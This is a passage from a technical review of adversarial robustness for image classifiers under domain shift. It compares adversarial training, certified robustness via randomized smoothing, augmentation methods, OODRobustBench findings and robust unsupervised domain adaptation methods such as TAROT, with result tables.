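| TRADES | 93.59% | 85.86% | 90.49% | 67.58% |

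PGD training raised robust accuracy at the unseen hospital from 0.10% to 61.04% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.2 points. That drop is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points for ordinary training and 1.8 for PGD training. An earlier abstract of the study claimed that adversarial training improved clean accuracy in unseen domains in this setting, but the published abstract claims only a minimal effect.

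Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less here than on TerraIncognita, but robustness transferred less well than clean accuracy did. Between the source hospitals and the new one, the PGD-trained model lost only 3.9 points of clean accuracy but 22.3 points of robust accuracy, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would notice little wrong. The share of clean accuracy that the model kept under attack fell from 87% to 67%, a much larger fall than on PACS.

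The 61.04% is also less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two classes. If half the patches contain tumour, a classifier that gives every patch the same label has 50% robust accuracy but is useless for diagnosis. TRADES is somewhat further above 50%, at 67.58%.

### Certified robustness

A better attack could still reduce accuracy below the level measured with AutoAttack. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated distance can change a prediction. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes randomised smoothing as the strongest way to obtain this guarantee.

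A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 length below the certified radius R can alter the answer, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

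This is a small distance for a PACS image. An attacker who changes all 150,528 pixel values equally reaches an ℓ2 distance of 0.32 after about a fifth of a brightness step, so this certificate gives no guarantee against an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255. Smoothing is also slow. Alhamoud and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. At that rate, the 3,929 PACS sketches would require 393 million passes through the network.

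Certified radii carried over well on PACS, where Alhamoud and colleagues report that the average radius for pixel changes fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain. They describe this as an average over correctly classified images. If so, it excludes images the classifier got wrong because of the domain shift, and the full loss was larger.

This is probably because a network that learns to ignore noise in the source domains can still ignore it in other domains. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a network trained without noisy images labelled 52.7% of target images correctly. Training on noisy source images raised this to 75.1%.

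Certified accuracy fell about four times as much on the hospital slides as on PACS. That fits the AutoAttack results, in which the share kept under attack also fell much further on slides. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, warns that people may expect too much of "guaranteed" robustness. For example, a certificate computed on one hospital's slides doesn't cover any slide from another hospital.

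Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, give two reasons why radii shrink under domain shift. A wrong prediction has a radius of zero, and a correct but less confident one has a smaller radius. They compared smoothing on plain handwritten digits with smoothing on Colored MNIST, where colour is misleading at test time. Accuracy was 72.03% on the plain digits and 21.01% on the coloured ones, and the average radius, counting errors as zero, fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Dividing each average radius by the accuracy gives an average of about 0.51 and 0.33 for correctly labelled images. Both effects therefore reduced the overall average, but lower accuracy reduced it more.

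Qiao and colleagues also tested four smoothing methods on an unseen DomainNet domain. The one that adds adversarial training had a slightly smaller average certified radius than smoothing with noise alone (0.110 versus 0.122). Another had a certified accuracy of 27% at every radius from 0 to 0.45. A classifier that gives every image the same label would produce this pattern, so the network had probably stopped distinguishing the classes.

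Their own method, GLEAN, reached an average radius of 0.209. It uses invariant risk minimisation and limits how far a pixel change can move the network's features. The size of the gain is uncertain. The networks had only four layers, and the DomainNet accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images.

### Visual similarity did not predict the loss

Alhamoud and colleagues found that two measures of similarity between source and target domains did not predict how well certified robustness carried over on PACS. The first, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the averages and spread of two image sets' features in a standard network. The second, R-FID, does the same with an attack-resistant network.

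Photographs were the clearest exception. They were the furthest from their sources by both measures, yet certified accuracy carried over to them best. For shifts in an image's position, the average certified radius was larger on photographs than on the paintings, cartoons and sketches used in training.

Pretraining probably explains much of this result. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and earlier results on clean PACS images showed that such a network recognises photographs almost perfectly without adapting to the other domains. FID compares the target only with the PACS sources, so it doesn't account for the photographs the network had already seen. Repeating the experiment from random weights would test this explanation.

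PACS also has only four domains, so a single exception can hide a real relationship. The finding is good evidence against using FID to certify that a target domain is safe, but weak evidence that similarity is irrelevant. A more useful measure might compare how reliably the same features predict the label in both domains, since a change in colour or staining that looks slight can still mislead a network that relies on those features.

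### Why robust training helps transfer learning

In transfer learning, a developer trains a network on one task and then fine-tunes it on labelled images from another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training on the first task improves clean accuracy on the second. They compared ImageNet networks trained with and without attacks after adapting them to 12 other datasets.

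With the network frozen and only a new last layer trained, the robust networks were more accurate on all 12 datasets, averaging 73.6% compared with 68.5%. With the whole network fine-tuned, the robust networks were more accurate on nine datasets, but the average gain was under one percentage point. They were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

Alhamoud and colleagues found the reverse on unseen domains, where ordinary training always had the highest clean accuracy. They point out that transfer learning, unlike domain generalisation, lets the network learn from target images. In transfer learning, fitting a new last layer to a frozen robust network was enough to bring out its advantage. Robust networks may therefore have good features for the target, but a last layer fitted to the sources may combine them badly. A developer could test this by freezing the PACS networks, fitting a new last layer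 on labelled sketches and comparing adversarial with ordinary training. This would only diagnose the cause, because the sketches would no longer be unseen.

The two studies also use adversarial training at different stages. Salman and colleagues attacked the images during ImageNet training and then fine-tuned normally. Alhamoud and colleagues started from an ordinary ImageNet network and attacked the images during fine-tuning, when there were far fewer images to learn from. Starting the PACS experiment from a robust ImageNet network would show how much the stage matters.

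The training budget may also matter. Salman and colleagues chose the best budget for each dataset, which requires target labels. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. The ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 that Alhamoud and colleagues used allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 3.04 on a 224 × 224 image. The comparison is rough because the two norms allow different attacks, but it suggests that their budget was well above the best one for clean accuracy. A smaller budget might reduce accuracy on unseen domains less, or even improve it.

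Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy under domain shift, at least outside image classification. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts In Bioacoustics* (Heinrich, Rauch et al., 2025) reports a benefit for networks that classify bird sounds.

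## Adding augmentation to adversarial training

Adversarial training gives a network real robustness in an unseen domain, while MixUp alone gives it almost none. A developer can combine the two by attacking augmented images during training. Augmentation may help adversarial training more than ordinary training, because adversarial training overfits badly and more varied images slow the overfitting.

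### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images rises at first, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Clean accuracy keeps improving on both sets, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy won't notice the problem.

Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, note that a network can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, while good networks at the time typically scored below 50% on the test images. The network is in effect memorising the attacks around each training image.

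In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) eliminated robust overfitting by adding 500,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10 to the training data. Augmentation adds variety without the need to collect more images, but three earlier studies had found no augmentation that beat random crops. MixUp slowed the overfitting, but its best robust accuracy was no higher than that of random crops with early stopping.

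### Weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues found that MixUp and similar methods do help if the developer also averages the network's weights over the course of training. The developer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the copy is roughly an average over the last thousand steps. The developer then uses the averaged weights for testing.

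The averaged network works much like a vote among snapshots of it from different training steps. A vote helps most when the snapshots are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting lowers the robust accuracy of later snapshots, whereas CutMix keeps it steady. Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix run and compared them on 10,000 attacked test images. On average, each snapshot misclassified 888 images that the other two classified correctly.

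They trained a 28-layer wide network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at ε = 8/255, then tested it with three attacks at the same ε. Two were versions of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, and the third targeted the wrong classes in turn.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, ordinary weights | Robust accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
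| MixUp | below random crops | 55.35% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% |

With averaged weights, MixUp gained 0.91 points over random crops and CutMix gained 3.06. The largest gain came from random crops, a classic augmentation, which added 4.70 points over no augmentation.

MixUp's gain could be due to chance. In ten repeat runs, robust accuracy varied by about 0.39 points with random crops and 0.24 with CutMix. If it varies as much with MixUp as with random crops, MixUp's lead of 0.91 points is less than two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. CutMix's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

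CutMix also improved robust accuracy on every other network tested, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. It raised clean accuracy on all the wide networks but lowered it on an 18-layer ResNet, from 83.12% to 80.57%. Small networks may lack the capacity to fit images that are both attacked and heavily augmented.

### Why MixUp gains less than CutMix

MixUp worked best in adversarial training with α = 0.2, which leaves most blends close to one of the original images. Robust accuracy fell steadily as α increased. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had used α = 1 for ordinary training on the same dataset. Attacked images are already hard to fit, and strong blending seems to make them too hard.

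The amount of change can't be the whole problem, because CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide on 32 × 32 images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a robust network needs intact low-level features, such as edges and fine texture. Pasting a patch preserves these features both inside and outside it, while averaging two images damages them everywhere. They also found that inverting an image's colours or reducing their number lowered robust accuracy, which supports this explanation.

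MixUp may also add less variety than CutMix. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of the study, compares augmented images with real ones using a measure of perceptual similarity. The most similar image was in the training set for 95.9% of MixUp images and in the test set for 0.3%. For CutMix, the figures were 84.0% and 4.5%. New photographs of the same kinds of objects should be equally likely to resemble either set, so both methods mostly produce variations on images the network has already seen.

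### Mixing before or after the attack

A developer can combine MixUp with adversarial training in at least three ways. One is to blend two images and attack the blend, and another is to attack the two images separately and blend the results. Bunk and colleagues propose a third, in which the attack changes both original images in order to raise the loss on their blend:

$$x'_m=\lambda\,(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)$$

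The attack adjusts λ as well as the perturbations δᵢ and δⱼ, so it can search more of the space between the two images. These are the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack, reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no MixUp | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
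| Joint attack | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Attacking before mixing probably does worst because the perturbations partly cancel. If λ is 0.5 and the attack brightens a pixel in one image but darkens it equally in the other, the blended pixel is the same as it would be without the attack. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also reports that mixing clean images before the attack gives more robustness than mixing attacked ones, but lower clean accuracy.

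Most of the benefit in the table disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD. The joint method gains 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy. Mixing before the attack gains 2.1 points under PGD and loses 0.2 under AutoAttack. MixUp therefore seems to make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing many of them. Bunk and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger network, where their best version gained 1.8 points under ten-step PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack.

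### Generated images in adversarial training

Generated images improve adversarial training much more than MixUp does. In the earlier version of their study, Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to generate a million new ones. Adding these raised the 28-layer network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73%. Training on the generated images alone worked better than training on the originals alone.

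This result is surprising because the generator had no information beyond the original training images. One explanation is that it produces much more varied images than MixUp or CutMix. About 22% of the generated images were most similar to a training image and 20% to a test image. Two other types of generator produced less varied images, and their gains were only 1.55 and 1.07 points.

A larger network reached 63.58% robust accuracy with the generated images and 64.20% when CutMix was added. On the 28-layer network, adding CutMix to the generated images did not change robust accuracy, so combining the two doesn't simply give the sum of their separate benefits. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 66.10% after training on 100 million generated images, close to the 65.88% that Rebuffi and colleagues got by adding 500,000 real photographs.

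This is better evidence that generated images help than Hemati and colleagues' comparison on attacked sketches, because the attacks were stronger and the generator used no outside data. But the test images were photographs from a familiar domain, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain on sketches.

### How OODRobustBench tests robust models

*OODRobustBench* measures how much adversarial robustness remains when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. Li and colleagues tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, on 23 dataset shifts. They took 187 of the models from earlier work and trained the rest. Each model was trained on a single source, either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the study complements the multi-source tests by Alhamoud and colleagues.

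Eight of the shifts are natural, four for each source dataset. They include new photographs collected in much the same way as the source data, photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and artistic renderings such as drawings and paintings. The other 15 are synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The overall score gives equal weight to the average over the natural shifts and the average over the corruptions, so each natural dataset counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption for a thirtieth.

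Testing one model requires 80 separate evaluations, too many for AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times as fast. On familiar images, its robust accuracies differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points. On ten models tested under distribution shift, the two attacks' results never differed by more than 0.4 points. The evaluation is therefore much more reliable than one based on FGSM or a short PGD run.

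Under dataset shift, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 points for those with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It fell from 70.7% to 44.4% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model and from 59.8% to 23.6% for the most robust ImageNet model.

Lower clean accuracy explains less than half of the CIFAR-10 model's loss of accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, a factor of 0.82, while the share of that accuracy it kept under attack fell from 76% to 58%, a factor of 0.77. A training method that only improved recognition of shifted images would therefore leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

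### The linear trend

For most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on familiar images, and the line accounts for over 90% of the variation between models (R² > 0.9). Clean accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images doesn't predict robust accuracy under shift, so a developer has to measure robustness directly.

The 2023 preprint of the study gives these fitted lines for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, where x is a model's robust accuracy on familiar images in per cent:

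$$\text{natural shifts}=0.64x-6.30,\qquad \text{corruptions}=0.79x-4.16$$

The most robust model in the study, a large network trained with diffusion-generated images, has x = 70.76. The lines predict 0.64 × 70.76 − 6.30 = 38.99% on natural shifts and 0.79 × 70.76 − 4.16 = 51.74% on corruptions. The average of the two predictions is 45.36%, less than one percentage point above the measured robust accuracy of 44.49%.

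On average, each extra point of robust accuracy on familiar images adds about 0.7 points on shifted ones. This slope is constant, so Li and colleagues' term for the pattern, diminishing returns, is slightly misleading. They use it because more robust models lose more points under shift, but those models also keep a larger fraction of their robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model kept 63% under shift, while a much weaker one kept 58%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%.

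The trend is least reliable for shifts that resemble a new domain. Li and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 version of the artistic renderings by shrinking them to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy on these images fell by an average of 38 points, more than twice the overall average, and the linear fit was relatively poor. The fit got worse when they left out the weaker models. The trend is therefore a rough guide for a developer choosing among strong models for use on sketches.

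### What the ceilings mean

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on familiar images. In the example, that model would reach 57.70% on natural shifts and 74.84% on corruptions, or 66% overall. The corresponding ceiling is 71% for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget and 43% for ImageNet. They conclude that improving existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness under shift.

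These ceilings are extrapolations, not mathematical limits. They assume that the line stays straight for another 29 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 model, where there is no data, and that future methods will turn robustness on familiar images into robustness on shifted images at the same rate as present ones. A method that changes how a network recognises objects could have a steeper line.

The ceiling also depends on which shifts are in the test. One of the four natural datasets for ImageNet consists of photographs selected because several ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. Including them lowers the average, and therefore the ceiling. The ceilings for individual shifts range from nearly 0% to 100%, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for any particular new domain.

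The conclusion is still reasonable as a warning about current methods. On ImageNet photographs with added fog, for example, the slope is about 0.1, so a developer who raised robust accuracy on familiar images by ten points would gain only about one point on the foggy ones.

### Effective robustness

Since models that are more robust on familiar images usually do better on shifted ones too, higher robust accuracy under shift doesn't show that a method helps with the shift itself. Effective robustness removes the part that the trend explains:

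$$\text{effective robustness}=R_{\text{shifted}}-\beta\big(R_{\text{familiar}}\big)$$

Here R is robust accuracy, and β is the fitted line that predicts robust accuracy under shift from robust accuracy on familiar images. A positive value means the model does better than the line predicts. The model in the worked example scores about −0.9 points. Li and colleagues call this measure "adversarial effective robustness", adding "adversarial" because researchers first used "effective robustness" for clean accuracy.

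A model with high effective robustness may still be a poor choice. One network trained against colour changes scored 2.6 points above the trend but had only 3.4% robust accuracy under shift. The choice of which model to deploy should therefore depend on robust accuracy, though effective robustness is useful for understanding what a method does.

### Whether augmentation beats the trend

Li and colleagues compared augmentation methods on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. One was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other was a wide convolutional network with 34 layers. The methods included TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit of random strength to each image, and IDBH, which combines several kinds of edits with strengths chosen to suit adversarial training.

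| Network | Augmentation | Familiar images, attacked | Shifted images, attacked | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Random crops | 47.02% | 28.85% | 0.54 |
| Transformer | CutMix | 47.45% | 29.89% | 1.27 |
| Transformer | TrivialAugment | 46.61% | 29.56% | 1.54 |
| Transformer | IDBH | 51.55% | 32.08% | 0.54 |
| Convolutional | Random crops | 52.42% | 31.55% | −0.61 |
| Convolutional | CutMix | 53.89% | 31.71% | −1.50 |
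| Convolutional | TrivialAugment | 54.18% | 32.94% | −0.47 |
| Convolutional | IDBH | 55.56% | 32.99% | −1.41 |

All three stronger methods raised robust accuracy under shift on both networks, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. IDBH gave the highest robust accuracy on both. On the transformer, its effective robustness was the same as with random crops, so its gain under shift matched what the trend predicts from its gain on familiar images.

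On the convolutional network, CutMix gained 1.47 points on familiar images. Given the trend's slope of about 0.7, it should have gained roughly one point under shift, but it gained only 0.16. Averaging over the two networks, Li and colleagues conclude that every advanced method they tried except TrivialAugment lowered effective robustness. But CutMix's average combines a rise of 0.7 on the transformer with a fall of 0.9 on the convolutional network. The differences are small and the table doesn't include repeat runs, so the safest conclusion is that augmentation stays close to the trend.

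The comparison doesn't include MixUp. If MixUp follows the trend, its uncertain gain of 0.91 points on familiar images would become about 0.65 points under shift. It might do better when it can blend images from several source domains, but we can't tell from these models because each was trained on only one.

Generated images brought a much larger gain. On a 70-layer network, they raised robust accuracy from 57.24% to 66.24% on familiar images and from 35.90% to 42.76% on shifted ones. Effective robustness rose by only 0.44 points, so nearly all of the improvement on shifted images again followed the trend. Extra real photographs had almost the same effect.

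Li and colleagues also name four adversarial training methods that might raise robustness beyond their predictions, mostly against new types of attack on familiar images. Three of them beat the trend by 9 to 16 points on new attacks, but on shifted images they ranged from about one point below the trend to exactly on it. The fourth, which limits how much a network's features vary under attack, beat the trend on shifted images by about 1.5 points.

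### Robustness that collapses under noise

Some models that are robust on familiar images lose most of their robustness when random noise is added before the attack. The worst case was a 28-layer wide network trained with generated images and HAT, a variant of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 60.9% on familiar images but fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the other models fell by 9 points on average. It ranked 22nd on familiar images and 57th after Li and colleagues included shifted images and new attacks.

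HAT itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because three other networks trained with it were unaffected. Generated images alone aren't the cause either, since one of those three networks also used them.

Augmentation may be responsible in other models. Robustness consistently collapsed under noise in models trained with IDBH or AutoAugment, which applies edits chosen by an automatic search, but not in models trained with the other augmentation methods tested. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an image edit that only these two methods use, but they haven't identified it. On familiar images, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy in tests by Rebuffi and colleagues but raised it on both networks in *OODRobustBench*.

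An overall score can hide such a collapse. The three types of noise make up a fifth of the corruptions and so a tenth of the overall score. A model that lost an extra 20 points on each would score only two points lower overall. A developer who expects noisy images, such as photographs taken in poor light, should therefore test for noise separately before choosing IDBH, even though it looks like the best augmentation in the table.

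### High accuracy under shift with no robustness

Augmentation and related methods can make a network very good at recognising shifted images but no harder to attack. Li and colleagues compared CARD-Deck, which ranked first on RobustBench's list of models for common corruptions, with an ordinary adversarially trained network.

| Model | Familiar, clean | Familiar, attacked | Shifted, clean | Shifted, attacked |
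|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% | 30.2% |

CARD-Deck's accuracy on the shifted images was 19 points higher, but the attack defeated it almost completely. Another leading model for corruptions had 80.3% clean accuracy under shift and 0.0% robust accuracy. This is strong evidence that a developer can't infer robustness to attack from accuracy under domain shift, or vice versa.

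The budget of 8/255 is large for models without adversarial training, so the test can't show whether CARD-Deck resists smaller changes better than an ordinarily trained network does. But it does rule out CARD-Deck as a substitute for adversarial training at that budget.

The study tested only one combination of adversarial training and domain generalisation, a method by Ibrahim and colleagues that treats different attacks as domains. Its robust accuracy under shift was 26.2%, four percentage points lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. Li and colleagues suggest treating groups of images as the domains instead, which would be closer to how domain generalisation normally works.

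### Augmentation defences from 2025

Newer defences report larger gains from augmentation, but the results depend heavily on the attack used to test them. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, which avoids the computation needed to attack images throughout training. They first train a generator network to produce perturbations that fool a classifier, whose weights they reset to random values at the start of each pass through the data. They then freeze the generator and use its perturbations as augmentation when training the final network.

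On CIFAR-10, their network scored 92.29% on clean images, 54.62% under FGSM and 48.83% under PGD. Networks trained with MixUp and CutMix, without adversarial training, scored 6.22% and 4.89% respectively under PGD. The clean accuracy is far above what adversarial training usually allows, so the result would be remarkable if it held up. But the main comparison doesn't include AutoAttack, and the results contain two warning signs.

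PGD was weaker than FGSM on CIFAR-100 for every method in the comparison. The new network's accuracy was 19.50% under FGSM and 30.46% under PGD. Unless the two attacks had different budgets, PGD was not working properly.

Wang and colleagues also tested soft labels, which give the true class a probability slightly below 100% and spread the rest over the other classes. Adding them raised accuracy under attack from 3.75% to 44.15% for networks trained with AugMix, and from 4.60% to 16.67% for networks with no special augmentation. The starting figures match their FGSM results. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that soft labels contribute much of the robustness credited to MixUp, which mixes labels as well as images. That may be true, but soft labels also change a network's confidence, which can weaken gradient attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Running AutoAttack would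 help distinguish the two explanations.

Liu and Ojha (2025) do test their method, RegMix, with AutoAttack, so their evidence is better. RegMix adds terms to the adversarial training loss that pull together a network's predictions on an attacked image, a randomly perturbed version and the clean original. It doesn't mix images, despite its name. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 57.46% under ten steps of PGD, 1.38 points more than the method RegMix builds on. In their baseline results, standard PGD training scored 52.27% under 50 steps of PGD but 48.93% under AutoAttack, which shows why AutoAttack is needed even for adversarially trained networks.

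For a developer choosing an augmentation for adversarial training, the 2021 results for CutMix and generated images deserve more weight than the larger gains claimed for the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, because the 2021 gains held up under attacks as strong as AutoAttack or nearly so.

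## Using unlabelled images from the target domain

Developers can often collect images from the target domain even when they can't label them. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of slides but no pathologist with time to mark the tumours. If training uses those slides, the hospital is no longer an unseen domain, and the task becomes unsupervised domain adaptation.

Adversarial training needs the true label of each image, both to compute the loss that the attack increases and to train the network to predict the correct class. Most methods that use unlabelled images therefore guess the labels.

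### Training on guessed labels

The simplest method first adapts an ordinary network to the target domain using only clean (unattacked) images. One common way to do this is DANN, which trains a second network to tell from an image's features which domain it came from, and trains the first network to produce features that make this difficult. The adapted network, called the teacher, then labels every target image. A new network trains on attacked versions of those images with the teacher's labels, called pseudo-labels. The teacher doesn't have to be robust, because it labels only clean images.

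Yang and colleagues give a bound that shows how much wrong guesses can cost. With g for the teacher and h for the new network, it is

$$R_T^{\mathrm{rob}}(h)\;\le\;\Pr_T\big[\text{some allowed } x' \text{ has } h(x')\neq g(x)\big]+R_T(g)$$

If the new network h mislabels an attacked image, either h disagrees with the teacher's label for the clean image or that label was wrong. Suppose the teacher mislabels 30% of clean target images, and an attacker can make h disagree with the teacher's labels on 20%. The robust error of h is then at most 50%. Adversarial training on the teacher's labels reduces the disagreement, but only a better teacher reduces the error in the labels themselves.

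### How wrong labels feed back

Some methods have no separate teacher, so the network trains on its own predictions. Training on a wrong prediction makes the network more confident in the mistake. Adversarial training can make this worse because it tends to lower accuracy on clean images, producing more wrong predictions.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe a related conflict. Many methods train one network to give the same answer to the clean and attacked versions of an image. Without a true label, the network can do this by changing its answer for the clean image to match its wrong answer for the attacked one. To avoid this, they first adapt a network, then freeze it and use its predictions to train a second, robust network.

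In *DART*, Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) measured how much the source of the labels for unlabelled images matters. They trained on labelled PACS photographs and unlabelled sketches, then attacked other sketches with AutoAttack at 2/255. Accuracy under attack was 75.4% when a fixed teacher labelled the training sketches and 67.9% when the network labelled them itself. It was 79.5% when the current network replaced the teacher only when it was more accurate, but they used labelled sketches to check this.

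Training a network on its own predictions doesn't always hurt it. When Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, this approach reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 85.1% using a fixed teacher. The feedback can presumably reinforce correct predictions too, if enough of the early ones are right.

*Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training* (Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo, February 2026) reports early results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, comparing two versions of TRADES that don't use labels. The first trains the network's predictions under attack to match its own clean predictions, and the second trains them to match a fixed teacher's. At the strongest corruption, doubling β, the weight on this matching term, lowered clean accuracy from 56.6% to 46.7% in the first version, but only from 64.2% to 63.2% in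 the second. The fixed teacher also gave higher accuracy under PGD at every setting.

### What each method adds

*Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents RFA, which doesn't attack any images during adaptation and so doesn't have to guess labels for attacks. Its robustness comes from adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For each batch, RFA uses one of these networks to measure the similarity between every pair of images, and trains the adapted network to reproduce those similarities. The adapted network starts from a weakly robust ImageNet model.

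In *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lo and Patel (2022) introduce ARTUDA, which attacks each target image to move the network's predicted probabilities as far as possible from those for the clean image. It then trains the network to bring the two sets of probabilities back together. ARTUDA also aligns the source domain with both clean and attacked target images.

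Lo and Patel rejected fixed guessed labels after clean accuracy fell to 33.1% on VisDA, a dataset with computer renderings as the source and photographs as the target. They blame wrong labels, but the labels came from an ordinary DANN network, and such a network scored 73.2% in the same study, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Wang and colleagues later reached 77.7% clean accuracy on VisDA with labels from a similarly accurate teacher. They froze the batch-normalisation layers, which may partly explain the better result.

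SRoUDA trains a robust network on labels from a separate teacher, and keeps adjusting the teacher during this training. It doesn't align the two domains at this stage.

Wang and colleagues derived DART from a bound on robust target error. The bound is the sum of the error on source images, the difference between the domains, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains, with the last two measured on the worst-case attacked target images. DART therefore attacks target images both to cause wrong answers and to make them look less like source images. Huang and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method.

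TAROT trains on labels from a fixed teacher and aligns the domains. It also trains on the labelled source images, without attacking them, and starts from a robustly pretrained network.

### TAROT's bound

Yang and colleagues bound the robust target risk by three terms:

$$R_T^{\mathrm{rob}}(h)\;\le\;R_S^{(\rho)}(h)+d_h^{\mathrm{rob}}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the error on clean source images, where a correct answer with a margin below ρ also counts as a partial error. The third term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, and computing it requires target labels.

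The middle term measures the gap between clean source images and attacked target images. It compares h with a second classifier that labels the clean images in both domains. The term is the largest possible increase in their disagreement from clean source images to attacked target images, over all choices of the second classifier. If it is small, any classifier that agrees with h on the source must also mostly agree with it on the attacked target. The best classifier for both domains is one such classifier, so h should usually be right. TAROT trains an extra output layer to act as the second classifier, and trains the features to limit how much that layer can disagree with h.

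The bound indicates what training should reduce, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the error. The finite-sample version adds a term 2εL/ρ, where L is the fastest rate at which the network's scores change near a target image. Even after adversarial training at 8/255, Yang and colleagues measured an average rate of about 1,000. This term is then about 64/ρ, which exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, unless ρ is above 64.

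### Results on OfficeHome

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on all 12 pairs of OfficeHome domains. They used the same perturbation budget to train each method on attacked images and to test it with AutoAttack, except that RFA doesn't train on attacked images.

| Method | Clean, models for 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 27.03% | 7.86% | 25.91% |
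| RFA | 55.00% | 8.49% | 26.84% |
| SRoUDA | 65.45% | 42.52% | 61.26% |
| Guessed labels, fixed teacher | 66.00% | 44.38% | 63.12% |
| TAROT | 68.29% | 46.80% | 63.75% |

The published averages for SRoUDA are the same as its result for a single pair of domains, so the table gives the averages of its 12 results instead.

Ordinary adaptation had 0.0% accuracy under attack at 16/255. Using guessed labels with robust pretraining raised this to 44.38%, and the rest of TAROT added 2.42 points. TAROT led by only 0.63 points at 8/255 and had no lead on VisDA. It helped more on DomainNet at 4/255, where average accuracy under attack with sketches as the target was 19.3% with guessed labels and 22.9% with TAROT.

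The simple method's results depend heavily on the network it starts from. The next table shows its accuracy under AutoAttack on the three OfficeHome pairs with photographs as the target, when it starts from an ordinary or a robust ImageNet network.

| Budget | Guessed labels, ordinary start | Guessed labels, robust start | TAROT, ordinary start | TAROT, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.0% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
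| 4/255 | 58.0% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
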